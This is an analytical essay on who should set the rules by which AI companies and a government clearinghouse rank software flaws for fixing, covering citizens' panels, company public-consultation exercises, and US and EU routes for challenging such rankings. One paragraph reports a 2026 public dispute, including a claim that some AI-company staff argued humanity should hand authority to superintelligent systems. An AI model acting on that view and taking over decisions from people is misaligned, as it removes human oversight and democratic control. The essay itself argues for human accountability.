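Nobody has to act on a citizens' panel's recommendation unless a law requires it or the organiser has promised to. One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with ending long political deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion, but voters made the final decisions in referendums. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, but he rejected some and parliament weakened others, so One Project overstates their force when it calls them binding. An AI company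 that convened a panel could promise beforehand to adopt its rule or to publish, within 60 days, reasons for rejecting any part of it. Public bodies such as NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, have tried panels on priorities of this kind.

### What AI companies did with public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI. Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on 30. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants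 contributed 1,127 more. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and ideas that this kind of training couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275.

The researchers then trained one test model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas, but the public's set put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles for its Claude 3 models. The participants influenced a real product, but the company decided which of their ideas to use.

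Meta has used discussion more than voting. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a 2022 forum where nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, both on generative AI. At the forum that Democracy Technologies covered, participants attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and one on how chatbots should interact with people.

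For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. The company compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed mostly on political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after internal reviews the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check with the participants that the final wording reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. That would be a serious defect in an exercise about software flaws, where moving one flaw up the queue delays the repair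 of others.

In November 2025, six companies jointly consulted the public on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in the discussions. Outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and became more open to medical or financial uses if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the event "public consultation" and a step towards understanding what people expect, but doesn't commit Meta to any change.

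| Exercise | Who set the agenda | Did the company have to follow the result? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The researchers chose the topic and first statements; participants added others | No | A test model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Meta and its research partners | It announced no such duty | None named in these accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI chose the prompts | No, internal reviews decided | Some changes to the Model Spec |
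| Six companies, 2025 | The companies and Stanford, with outside checks on the briefings | They announced no such duty | None named in these accounts |

Stanford planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. But Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for Claude that January, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts but none from the public. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week. Interviews on that scale can show what people hope for and fear, but the users didn't debate with one another or vote on a rule.

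Landemore wants AI companies to start with a worldwide consultation through their chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. People would then debate the draft online and, if time allowed, national assemblies and a final global one would revise it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and that the models summarising people's views have unusual values. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. For a rule about software flaws, an ordinary panel of 60 people would be easier to check than a summary of millions of chats, and could still finish within a few months.

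None of these exercises dealt with software flaws. The closest was a poll described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. This suggests that organisers can ask ordinary citizens to discuss technical regulation, although judging a law about hiring or loan decisions probably takes less background knowledge than judging a rule for prioritising patches.

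WeBuildAI, a food-donation project, is a better model for setting priorities. Mushkani and colleagues report that donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm to decide who would receive each donation. In tests on past data, it sent more food to poorer areas with little access to food than human dispatchers had. The participants also said they trusted the process more. Unlike a panel chosen by lot, they had a direct interest in the outcome, and nobody needed to keep the donations secret. But the project shows that people without technical training can produce a working priority rule, and that such a rule can favour people the old system served badly.

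### Arnstein's ladder and the "Right to AI"

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder of citizen participation" to distinguish real power from the appearance of it. It has eight rungs:

1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

On the two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, officials try to educate or "cure" people without giving them any influence. Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism because people may be informed and give their views but can't make anyone act on them. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three rungs.

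Anthropic's public ledger of flaws would be on the third rung, since it informs outsiders. The company forums belong on the fourth. A hospital representative with one seat on a company's committee, whom the other members could always outvote, would be on the fifth. A panel would reach the seventh only if the company had bound itself to use the panel's rule.

Mushkani and colleagues build on this ladder in their proposal for a "Right to AI". They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who argued that residents should shape their cities instead of leaving them to planners and markets. AI has become part of society's infrastructure, they say, so the people who live with it should help to decide its aims and acceptable risks. They also argue that the public produced much of the data that AI systems learn from. They describe four tiers of control, which could apply to software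 flaws as follows:

| Tier | Who has control | A possible version for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-based | Companies; users can send feedback | A hospital fills in a survey about a scanning tool |
| Private organisation-led | Companies, with some public input | Anthropic consults a panel and decides what to adopt |
| Government-controlled | Public agencies, which may consult people | The Treasury sets Gold Eagle's criteria after a consultation |
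| Citizen-controlled | Citizens, with help from experts | A panel sets the rule, and finders must apply it |

The tiers are ranked by how much control citizens have, not by how well the system protects them. A citizens' body with no legal power over AI companies could adopt an excellent rule that every finder ignored. Mushkani and colleagues partly accept this, since they want citizen control to complement regulation, not replace it. They also leave open who would pay for citizen control. Their critics worry that citizens' bodies would lack expertise or favour local interests. Separating value judgements from technical estimates answers much of the first concern, but a panel drawn from one country might still neglect users in another.

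### Public comment on agency rules

In the United States, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments from anyone and respond to significant objections before the rule takes effect. In principle, a rural clinic could use this procedure to object to a rule that ranks software flaws by number of installations.

Caputo explains that, in practice, organisations that comment regularly and can pay for experts dominate the process. Major proposals attract thousands or even millions of comments, most of them copies of form letters. Agencies can't study them all, so they give priority to well-argued objections from parties that might sue. Many of the people a rule affects never hear about it. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

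Caputo proposes using AI at three points in the process. A chatbot would first explain the proposed rule in plain language, with links to the agency's evidence. It would then help people say how the rule affects them, what they dispute and what they would prefer. Finally, the agency would use AI to group the comments by issue and answer each group. For example, a nurse whose clinic can't work from paper records for more than a day could connect that fact to the agency's estimate of losses. The agency would then have to address her point, which might otherwise have been filed away with thousands of other letters.

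He recognises that agencies could build chatbots that favour their own proposals, that interest groups could flood the process with fake comments, and that rich organisations would have better tools. He suggests checking samples of the chatbots' answers and confirming that commenters are real people. He also sees a danger in depending on outside suppliers. This danger would be especially serious for software flaws, because if an agency proposed a rule for AI companies that find flaws, one of those companies might supply the chatbot that explained it.

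Even with AI's help, commenters are self-selected. Gilman observes in *Democratizing AI* that people who come to public hearings tend to be better off, while others are working or looking after children. Choosing a panel by lottery and providing its members with payment and childcare deals with that problem more directly. Comments are better for collecting facts that a panel of 60 people would never think of. An agency could use both by giving the panel a summary of the comments before it votes.

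### Whom Americans trust, and the dispute of November 2026

Few Americans want AI companies to make these decisions alone. In a survey published by Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 people in November and December 2025 whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
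| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey counts against the view that companies should decide, especially as an AI company paid for it. It gives only limited support to citizens' panels, because independent experts came far ahead of every other institution and Anthropic reported no figure for panels of ordinary people. Although few respondents trusted the federal government, 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. They may have wanted someone to restrain the companies without trusting anyone very much to do it. The questions were about AI in general, and people might answer differently about which software flaws to fix first.

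In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much people should leave to machines. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that refusing would be irrational, or even unethical, once AI could prevent disasters better than any person. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

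Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

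His distinction between tasks and governing is useful for ranking software flaws. Checking whether an attacker needs a password is a task, which a model may soon do better than any person, but deciding that a clinic's losses count double is closer to governing. A company can unintentionally leave that decision to a model by asking it to rate severity without giving it a rule for weighing victims against each other. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as Amodei says, companies should be able to name the people who approved the rule for weighing victims. The same test applies to Meta and OpenAI, whose leaders praised human agency but whose forums and surveys left the final decisions to the companies.

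### Publicity, secrecy and small groups

Panels can give a company good publicity without changing what it does. Gilman calls this "window dressing", and says companies' advisory councils and consultants don't count as public participation because they give no power to the people AI affects. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* objects to any company involvement, arguing that a company shouldn't commission and fund a democratic process to regulate its own industry. The record so far supports these critics. In the exercises described above, the companies kept the right to ignore the public, and Anthropic wrote its latest constitution without the method it had tested in 2023.

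But the companies did learn things they would otherwise have missed, and a weak consultation can still improve a rule. The danger is that a company may cite the consultation as a reason to refuse stronger checks. A public body or independent foundation could convene the panel instead, funded by a levy on finders. Gilman would also have the public help set the goals of the process from the start. A panel that could only choose between two formulas supplied by Anthropic would have little power, even if Anthropic had to adopt its choice.

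Panel members don't need secret information about unpatched flaws to decide how much a hospital's losses should count, because they can consider the same question using old or invented flaws. Intelligence about planned attacks is harder to deal with, since officials may be unable to share it with the panel. The panel could write an exception for such threats into its rule, with a time limit so officials couldn't use it indefinitely.

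Small groups at high risk have more to fear from a panel. Suppose the forty clinics that share a records program treat 400,000 patients between them. That is about 0.12% of the US population, so a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include about one of those patients, and a panel of 60 would probably include none. The members might be generous to people unlike themselves, but they might prefer to protect the bank and the phone software they use every day.

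Huang and colleagues tried to guard against majority rule with a score called group-aware consensus. Software first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. For each statement, it then estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies these probabilities together:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose 90% of participants belong to a group that supports a rule with probability 0.9, and the other 10% belong to a group that supports it with probability 0.4. In a simple vote, the rule would win about 85% support. Its consensus score would be 0.36, well below the 0.723 that a statement needed in Anthropic's exercise.

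This would help a minority block a rule it disliked, but not pass one it needed. If the clinics' patients supported extra weight for clinics with probability 0.95 and everyone else did so with probability 0.6, the score would be 0.57. The proposal would fail, and the existing order, which puts the clinics last, would stay in place. The software also groups people by how they vote, so a single patient in a sample of 1,000 would never form a group.

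The Colorado poll suggests a better approach: recruit extra people from the places with most at stake. A panel on software flaws could include ten patients or staff from small rural hospitals, far more than a lottery would produce. They would still be a minority on a panel of 60, but the other members would have to listen to them before voting. The organisers could also set a protection that no vote could remove, such as a maximum wait for fixing any flaw that might endanger life.

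### A fair rule and a wrong ranking

Even a panel that did all this well would leave some hospitals with a reason to complain. Suppose it decides that losses at small clinics should count double, and every finder adopts the rule. A triage team then ranks the flaw in the records program at number 2,100 because the team's data omit the clinics that use the program. The ranking is wrong even though the rule is fair, and the panel can't correct it because it has disbanded and never had the power to hear individual cases.

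Mushkani and colleagues regard their Right to AI as broader than the right to contest an AI system's decision, because it lets people shape a system's aims instead of only correcting its output. Though broader, it doesn't include the right to contest a decision. Like Pettit's voters, a patient who helped write the rule would still need a way to challenge how a finder applied it.

Challenges to single cases can also reveal faults that nobody would notice by reading the rule. Caputo points out that correcting an algorithm changes every case it handles, whereas correcting one human official's mistake does little for anyone else. If the hospital's challenge showed that the triage model treated missing user data as zero users, the finder could fix the error for every obscure program in the queue. If several challenges showed that the rule worked badly, for example because finders couldn't agree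 on what counted as a small clinic, the organisers would have good reason to call the panel back.

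## What the law now lets people challenge

Suppose attackers break into the rural hospital through the flaw ranked number 2,100. They copy patients' records and shut down the hospital's systems for nine days. The managers later learn that somebody had known about the flaw for four months. The law treats the case very differently depending on whether that was an AI company or Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse.

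Present law gives the hospital some chance of getting money for its losses and less chance of changing the rule that put its software so low. If it had heard about the ranking in time, it would also have wanted an answer to its objection, but the law gives it almost no chance of getting one before an attack.

### Injury, cause and remedy in American courts

To sue in a US federal court, the hospital has to show that it suffered an injury, that the defendant's conduct led to it, and that a court order would probably help. After the break-in, the hospital can easily prove injury because it lost nine days' income and paid to restore its systems. Before the break-in, it faced only a risk, and federal courts are wary of suits about risks.

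In the leading case, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed that the government would intercept their calls and emails with people abroad, and some had spent money to avoid it. Willamette Law Online's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) reports the Supreme Court's ruling that neither the possibility of a future injury nor the cost of guarding against it was enough to sue, because the injury must be "certainly impending". A hospital that paid for extra monitoring because it feared a hidden flaw would be in a similar position. Four of the nine justices dissented, and Justice Breyer (2013) wrote for them that the interception was as likely "as are most future events" that common sense predicts.

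The Court has since accepted a "substantial risk" of injury in some cases, an easier test. That probably wouldn't help the hospital much, because VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, and few judges would call that chance substantial.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it even harder to sue over a risk of harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 people claim damages but not the other 6,332, because nobody outside the company had seen the mistake in their files. The Court said that a serious and imminent risk could justify an order to prevent the harm, but that risk alone could not justify damages. A hospital whose software has a neglected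 flaw that no attacker has used is in much the same position as the 6,332.

An association of hospitals might seem to have a better case, because a small risk to each member adds up. Suppose its members' software contains 200 published flaws, each with a 1.4% chance of exploitation. If the risks are independent, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^200 ≈ 0.94

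But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let environmental groups rely on the likelihood that some of their many members would be harmed. The groups had to identify at least one member who would be harmed. The hospitals' association can't identify such a member while the finder keeps the flaws secret.

Causation is a problem even after the attack. Criminals, not the finder, broke in, and the hospital has to show that a higher ranking would have protected it. For that, the maintainer would have had to write a patch, and the hospital to install it, within the four months. If the hospital usually takes six months to install patches, its claim is weak.

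A court can order payment for the nine lost days, but the hospital needs a separate basis for an order changing the rule. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. The hospital would likewise have to show that the same rule was likely to expose it to another attack.

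These limits apply to federal courts. State courts have their own rules on who can sue, and some allow more people to do so, but a claimant there must still identify a law that the ranking broke.

### Why judges leave an agency's priorities alone

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to review it. But the Act excludes decisions that the law leaves to the agency's discretion, and courts usually treat an agency's choice of priorities as one of those decisions.

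In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Death row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the use of drugs for executions when it had approved them only for other purposes, and the agency refused. The Court reasoned that an agency can't act against every violation and knows better than judges how to spend its staff and money. The presumption gives way if Congress has written guidelines for the agency to follow. Congress has written none for Gold Eagle, which exists because of an executive order.

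In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest and deport first. The states had shown that the guidelines cost them money, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that they had no standing to sue, because courts don't traditionally order the government to arrest or prosecute more people.

The hospital could fairly argue that its case differs from the Texas case because it wants the clearinghouse to check a piece of software, which is closer to a public service than to an arrest. The Court said in the Texas case that disputes involving government benefits might come out differently. But *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) weighs against this argument. The Indian Health Service had closed a programme for disabled children to spend the money elsewhere, and the Court unanimously held that judges couldn't review how an agency divided a general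 budget, which is a resource similar to analysts' time at a clearinghouse.

The hospital couldn't enforce the executive order against the government or against a company that took part in Gold Eagle. Section 5(c) disclaims any enforceable right against the government, and the text in the Federal Register adds "or any other person". The disclaimer doesn't affect any rights the hospital has under other laws.

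The right to petition for a rule is more promising than a lawsuit about a ranking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, any interested person can petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, and the agency has to respond, normally with brief reasons if it refuses. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges can review a refusal, although they defer heavily to the agency. An association of rural hospitals could petition the Treasury to make danger to patients one of Gold Eagle's criteria without waiting for an attack. It would have to prove an injury only if it challenged a refusal in court.

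The petition is the closest thing in American law to a recognised right to challenge a priority rule and get an answer. But the Treasury could reply that Congress never gave it power to make rules about software flaws. Agencies also often take years to answer, and a petition would be useless for moving one flaw up the queue this week.

### Private companies and negligence

None of this law applies if an AI company ranked the flaw. The Administrative Procedure Act covers only government authorities, and the constitutional right to due process also protects people mainly against government. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a customer sued her electricity supplier for cutting her off without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the supplier owed her no constitutional hearing because it was a private company, even though it was heavily regulated and had something close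 to a monopoly. An AI company that nobody licenses to find flaws has even weaker ties to government.

The hospital has no contract with the finder that could give it rights, so its remaining option is a claim in negligence, the ordinary law on careless harm. It would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care, that the company was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss the law compensates.

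The hardest part for the hospital would be showing that the company owed it a duty. American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from criminals, but it makes an exception for people who take on the job of protecting others and do it carelessly, if this increases the danger or if somebody relied on them. The hospital could argue that a company which collects thousands of flaws and promises to report the serious ones has taken on such a job. The company would reply that the flaw was there before it looked, and that the hospital couldn't have relied on a search it had never heard of. Under present law, the company probably has the better argument. The hospital would have a stronger case if the company had told the maintainer that it was handling the flaw, and the maintainer had stopped looking for a fix as a result.

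The kind of loss also matters. Many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as lost income. A patient physically injured because the hospital cancelled her treatment would avoid that obstacle, but she would be more likely to sue the hospital, because it owed her a duty of care and may have been slow to protect itself. A patient whose records the criminals stole has a fair chance of getting into federal court. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former ExecuPharm employee sue the company after a ransomware gang published her data. She didn't have to wait for anyone to misuse it.

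A claim that Gold Eagle was careless would face another barrier. The government has agreed to let people sue it for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. Choosing whether to fix a hospital's flaw or a bank's first would almost certainly count as policy. The hospital might have a better chance if a clerk had simply lost its report.

A negligence suit could still be worth bringing because, if a judge let it go forward, the hospital could demand the company's internal records, including the model's first severity rating and any later warnings. No other legal route gives an outsider that much information. But the records would come years after the attack, and probably only one hospital would receive them, under an order to keep them confidential.

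There is a good argument against making such suits easy to win. Broad liability would encourage companies to search less, which would leave more flaws for attackers. A company that found 38,000 flaws would face 38,000 possible lawsuits, which it could have avoided by never looking. A narrower duty would do less damage. For example, a law could make a finder liable only if it ignored specific evidence of danger that an operator had sent. That would give finders a reason to answer warnings like the hospital's letter without punishing them for having a long queue.

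### Decisions about people under Europe's data law

European law gives people an explicit right to challenge some automated decisions. Iwan-Sojka (2025), in *Legal Standing in Algorithmic Harm Cases*, summarises Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. There are exceptions, for instance when the person has consented, but even then she can usually give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human review the decision.

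In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily.

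The reasoning also fits software flaws well. Claude's severity rating is a score, and the people who later decide which flaws to check may rely on it heavily. If Article 22 covered software flaws, Anthropic couldn't avoid it just by pointing out that human reviewers make that later decision.

But Article 22 covers decisions about individual people, and a ranking of flaws is about code. The hospital is an organisation, so the GDPR doesn't protect it. The GDPR does protect the patients, who are worse off because of the ranking, but the model that ranked the flaw never processed the personal data in their records.

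Article 22 could apply to decisions about a person's place in the system, rather than the order of repairs. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access. If software alone rejected a European researcher's application, and the rejection seriously affected her work, she would have a plausible claim. A volunteer maintainer might also have one if a finder used an automated profile of his past behaviour to decide not to send him reports.

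After the attack, European patients have a better claim than American ones, but mainly against the hospital. The GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to keep it secure. In a separate case in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that fear of misuse after a data breach can itself count as damage. The patients could therefore claim compensation from the hospital for worry about their stolen records. The finder didn't control the records, so the hospital could have to pay for a delay it didn't cause or know about.

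### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text of the law, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

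The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover the systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, which are safety components in critical infrastructure. *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, lists this infrastructure as digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A family whose water supply failed because of such a system would have no right to an explanation under the article.

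A tool for ranking flaws would probably fall outside the right anyway. A recital to the Act says components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies this to a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intruders and puts it outside the high-risk category. The examples draw on guidelines still in draft, but the recital is part of the enacted text. A flaw-ranking tool doesn't obviously fit the Act's other high-risk uses either, such as hiring, education and policing.

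On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general. Amendments adopted that summer, published on EUR-Lex, postpone only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed most rules for those systems. The rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties that apply to them, now start on 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right effectively before then.

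Article 86 itself also doesn't require a company to change a decision after explaining it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation, calls for explanations good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. Under Article 85, a person or organisation can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act. The hospital could therefore complain, but it would have to identify a breach, and a low ranking isn't one.

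The hospital would do better to look at the maker of its records program. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals will be able to claim for injuries and some other losses caused by a defective product, and poor security can count as a defect. Hospitals can't claim under these rules, and volunteer-run open-source projects are exempt.

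### Groups that can sue for others

Most of these obstacles come from laws designed for one claimant with one identifiable injury. Environmental law has faced the same difficulty, since pollution spreads a small risk over many people and a river can't bring a lawsuit.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that most European countries and the EU have joined, gives environmental groups standing to challenge decisions. It defines the "public concerned" as people whom an environmental decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet national requirements count automatically. They can ask a court or another independent body to review a permit for a power station, for instance, and the procedure must not be prohibitively expensive.

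An environmental group in Germany challenged plans for a coal-fired power station at Lünen, near protected nature sites. German law let groups sue only over rules that protected individuals' rights, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that the group could also rely on rules that protected nature. An American group in the same position would have had to find a member who used the sites and would suffer from the plant.

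A software equivalent of the Aarhus Convention would let recognised associations of hospitals, patients or utilities challenge a priority rule on behalf of everyone exposed to it, without needing to know which flaws were in the queue. But Aarhus mostly concerns decisions by public authorities, which usually have to publish them. A law about AI companies would first have to make the companies publish their priority rules.

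Welfare cases show that group claims can work against algorithms too. Iwan-Sojka compares a Dutch case with an Australian one, both against governments.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare and tax fraud, mostly in poor districts. SyRI combined data from several agencies and produced reports on people who seemed likely to be cheating, which the government kept for two years. Several campaign groups and two citizens sued. The Hague District Court let the groups' case proceed because Dutch law allows an association to sue to protect other people's similar interests if its own statutes cover those interests. It dismissed the two citizens' claims because they couldn't point to concrete signs that SyRI had processed their data. Such signs were hard to find because the government didn't tell people that it had reports on them. In 2020, the court ruled that the law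 behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

Before the attack, the hospital has the same problem as the two citizens. It can't show that its software is in the queue, because the finder keeps the queue secret. The Dutch court didn't need to solve that problem once it had allowed the groups to sue, and a court hearing a group's challenge to a priority rule wouldn't need to either.

Australia's Robodebt system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and automatically demanded money from those it calculated had been overpaid. It treated people's income as steady, so it wrongly accused many casual and part-time workers. Six people brought a class action on behalf of a much larger group. Under Australian law, a class action must involve at least seven people with similar claims that raise a substantial common question. A law firm took the case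 on a no-win, no-fee basis because no other funding was available. The government admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation.

| | SyRI | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought the case | Campaign groups; the court refused two individuals | Six people, for a large group |
| What they had to show | That their statutes covered the interests at stake | Similar losses and a common legal question |
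| When they could sue | Before proving harm to any individual | After people had lost money |
| What they won | An end to the system's legal basis | Compensation |

Iwan-Sojka concludes that neither kind of case serves everyone. The Dutch groups got rid of the system but won no money for the people it had flagged, while the Australian claimants got money only because they could prove their losses. She compares only two cases, but her conclusion is convincing for software flaws too. Hospitals would need a Dutch-style claim to change a priority rule before an attack, and an Australian-style claim to recover their losses afterwards.

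### Procedures for challenging private decisions

Lawsuits are a slow way to dispute the kind of decision a company makes thousands of times a week. Legislators have sometimes given people a right to complain to the company itself, with rules about how it must respond. Legal scholars have looked to four such procedures as models for contesting AI decisions. The procedures differ in how precisely the law describes the steps and in whether it also sets a standard for deciding who should win.

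| Procedure | How precise are the steps? | Is there a test for who should win? |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting an automated decision under the GDPR | The law names the right but few steps | Hardly any |
| Asking a search engine to remove links about oneself | Mostly up to the search engine | Yes, privacy against the public's interest |
| Disputing material online under US copyright law | Very precise | Yes, copyright law, but the website doesn't have to apply it |
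| Disputing a credit card charge under US law | Very precise | Yes, a list of billing errors |

The copyright takedown procedure would be a bad model for rankings. A website that receives a valid complaint has to take the material down quickly or risk liability, and it normally puts the material back only after the user objects. If a complaint automatically moved a flaw up the queue, every operator would complain, and the queue would no longer reflect which flaws are most urgent.

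Credit card disputes are a much better model for challenging a single ranking. The cardholder writes to the card company, which has to acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within 90. She doesn't have to pay the disputed amount during the dispute. A company that ignores the procedure loses the right to collect up to $50, even if the charge was correct. This small penalty gives companies a reason to respond. A similar procedure for software flaws would need deadlines of a day or two and a list of errors that a finder must correct, such as assuming that an attacker needs a password.

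A dispute over a priority rule is about how much different people's losses should count, so the rule can't be tested against a list of errors. A challenge to it needs the fixed steps of the credit card procedure and a test like the one for search engines, under which the company must weigh one interest against another. The finder might have to show that it had considered people who can't protect themselves, and explain why their losses didn't change the order. An association should be able to bring the challenge, although none of the four procedures was designed mainly for that. If the company rejected the challenge, the association would need another body to appeal to, just as people can go to a data protection authority when a search engine refuses to remove a link.

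### Duties that outsiders can't enforce

Legislators could easily write a law about priorities that looks protective and gives the hospital nothing to use. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose four questions to ask about any document that governs AI:

- Whom does the AI affect?
- Which harms does anyone keep track of?
- Where can people take a complaint?
- Who can put a mistake right?

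A document that answers only the first two questions makes AI visible to officials but doesn't let anyone contest it. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an agency's duty, which its superiors enforce, from a right that an affected person can invoke.

Gaikwad and colleagues tested the approach in North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina requires its agencies to inventory and monitor their AI systems. A state document also says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people whom an AI system may affect, but it disclaims any enforceable right, as Executive Order 14409 does, so a person who gets no notice can't enforce the requirement. The researchers found no document in force that gave people a specific right to challenge or correct the state's AI-assisted decisions. People keep their general rights,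 such as appealing a denial of state benefits, but they may not know that AI was involved.

Canada has gone further in publishing what its government uses. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed the federal government's entire public AI register and found it especially uninformative about officials' discretion, dependence on outside infrastructure, and uncertainty. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the study as describing AI use that the public can see but not contest. If the register listed a tool for ranking software flaws, a hospital might learn that the tool existed but not where to send an objection. Canadians' means of challenging AI decisions depend on a directive that the executive can amend, and a proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025.

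These protections can disappear quickly. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept the AI inventories and a right of appeal. That right is much less useful to someone who doesn't know a decision has been made. Statutes take longer to pass but are harder to withdraw. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review, although only the attorney general can enforce it.

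Gold Eagle answers at most the first two questions. It has no route for objections, and no published document names an official who must correct a mistake. Anthropic's policy also answers the other two, but only for maintainers.

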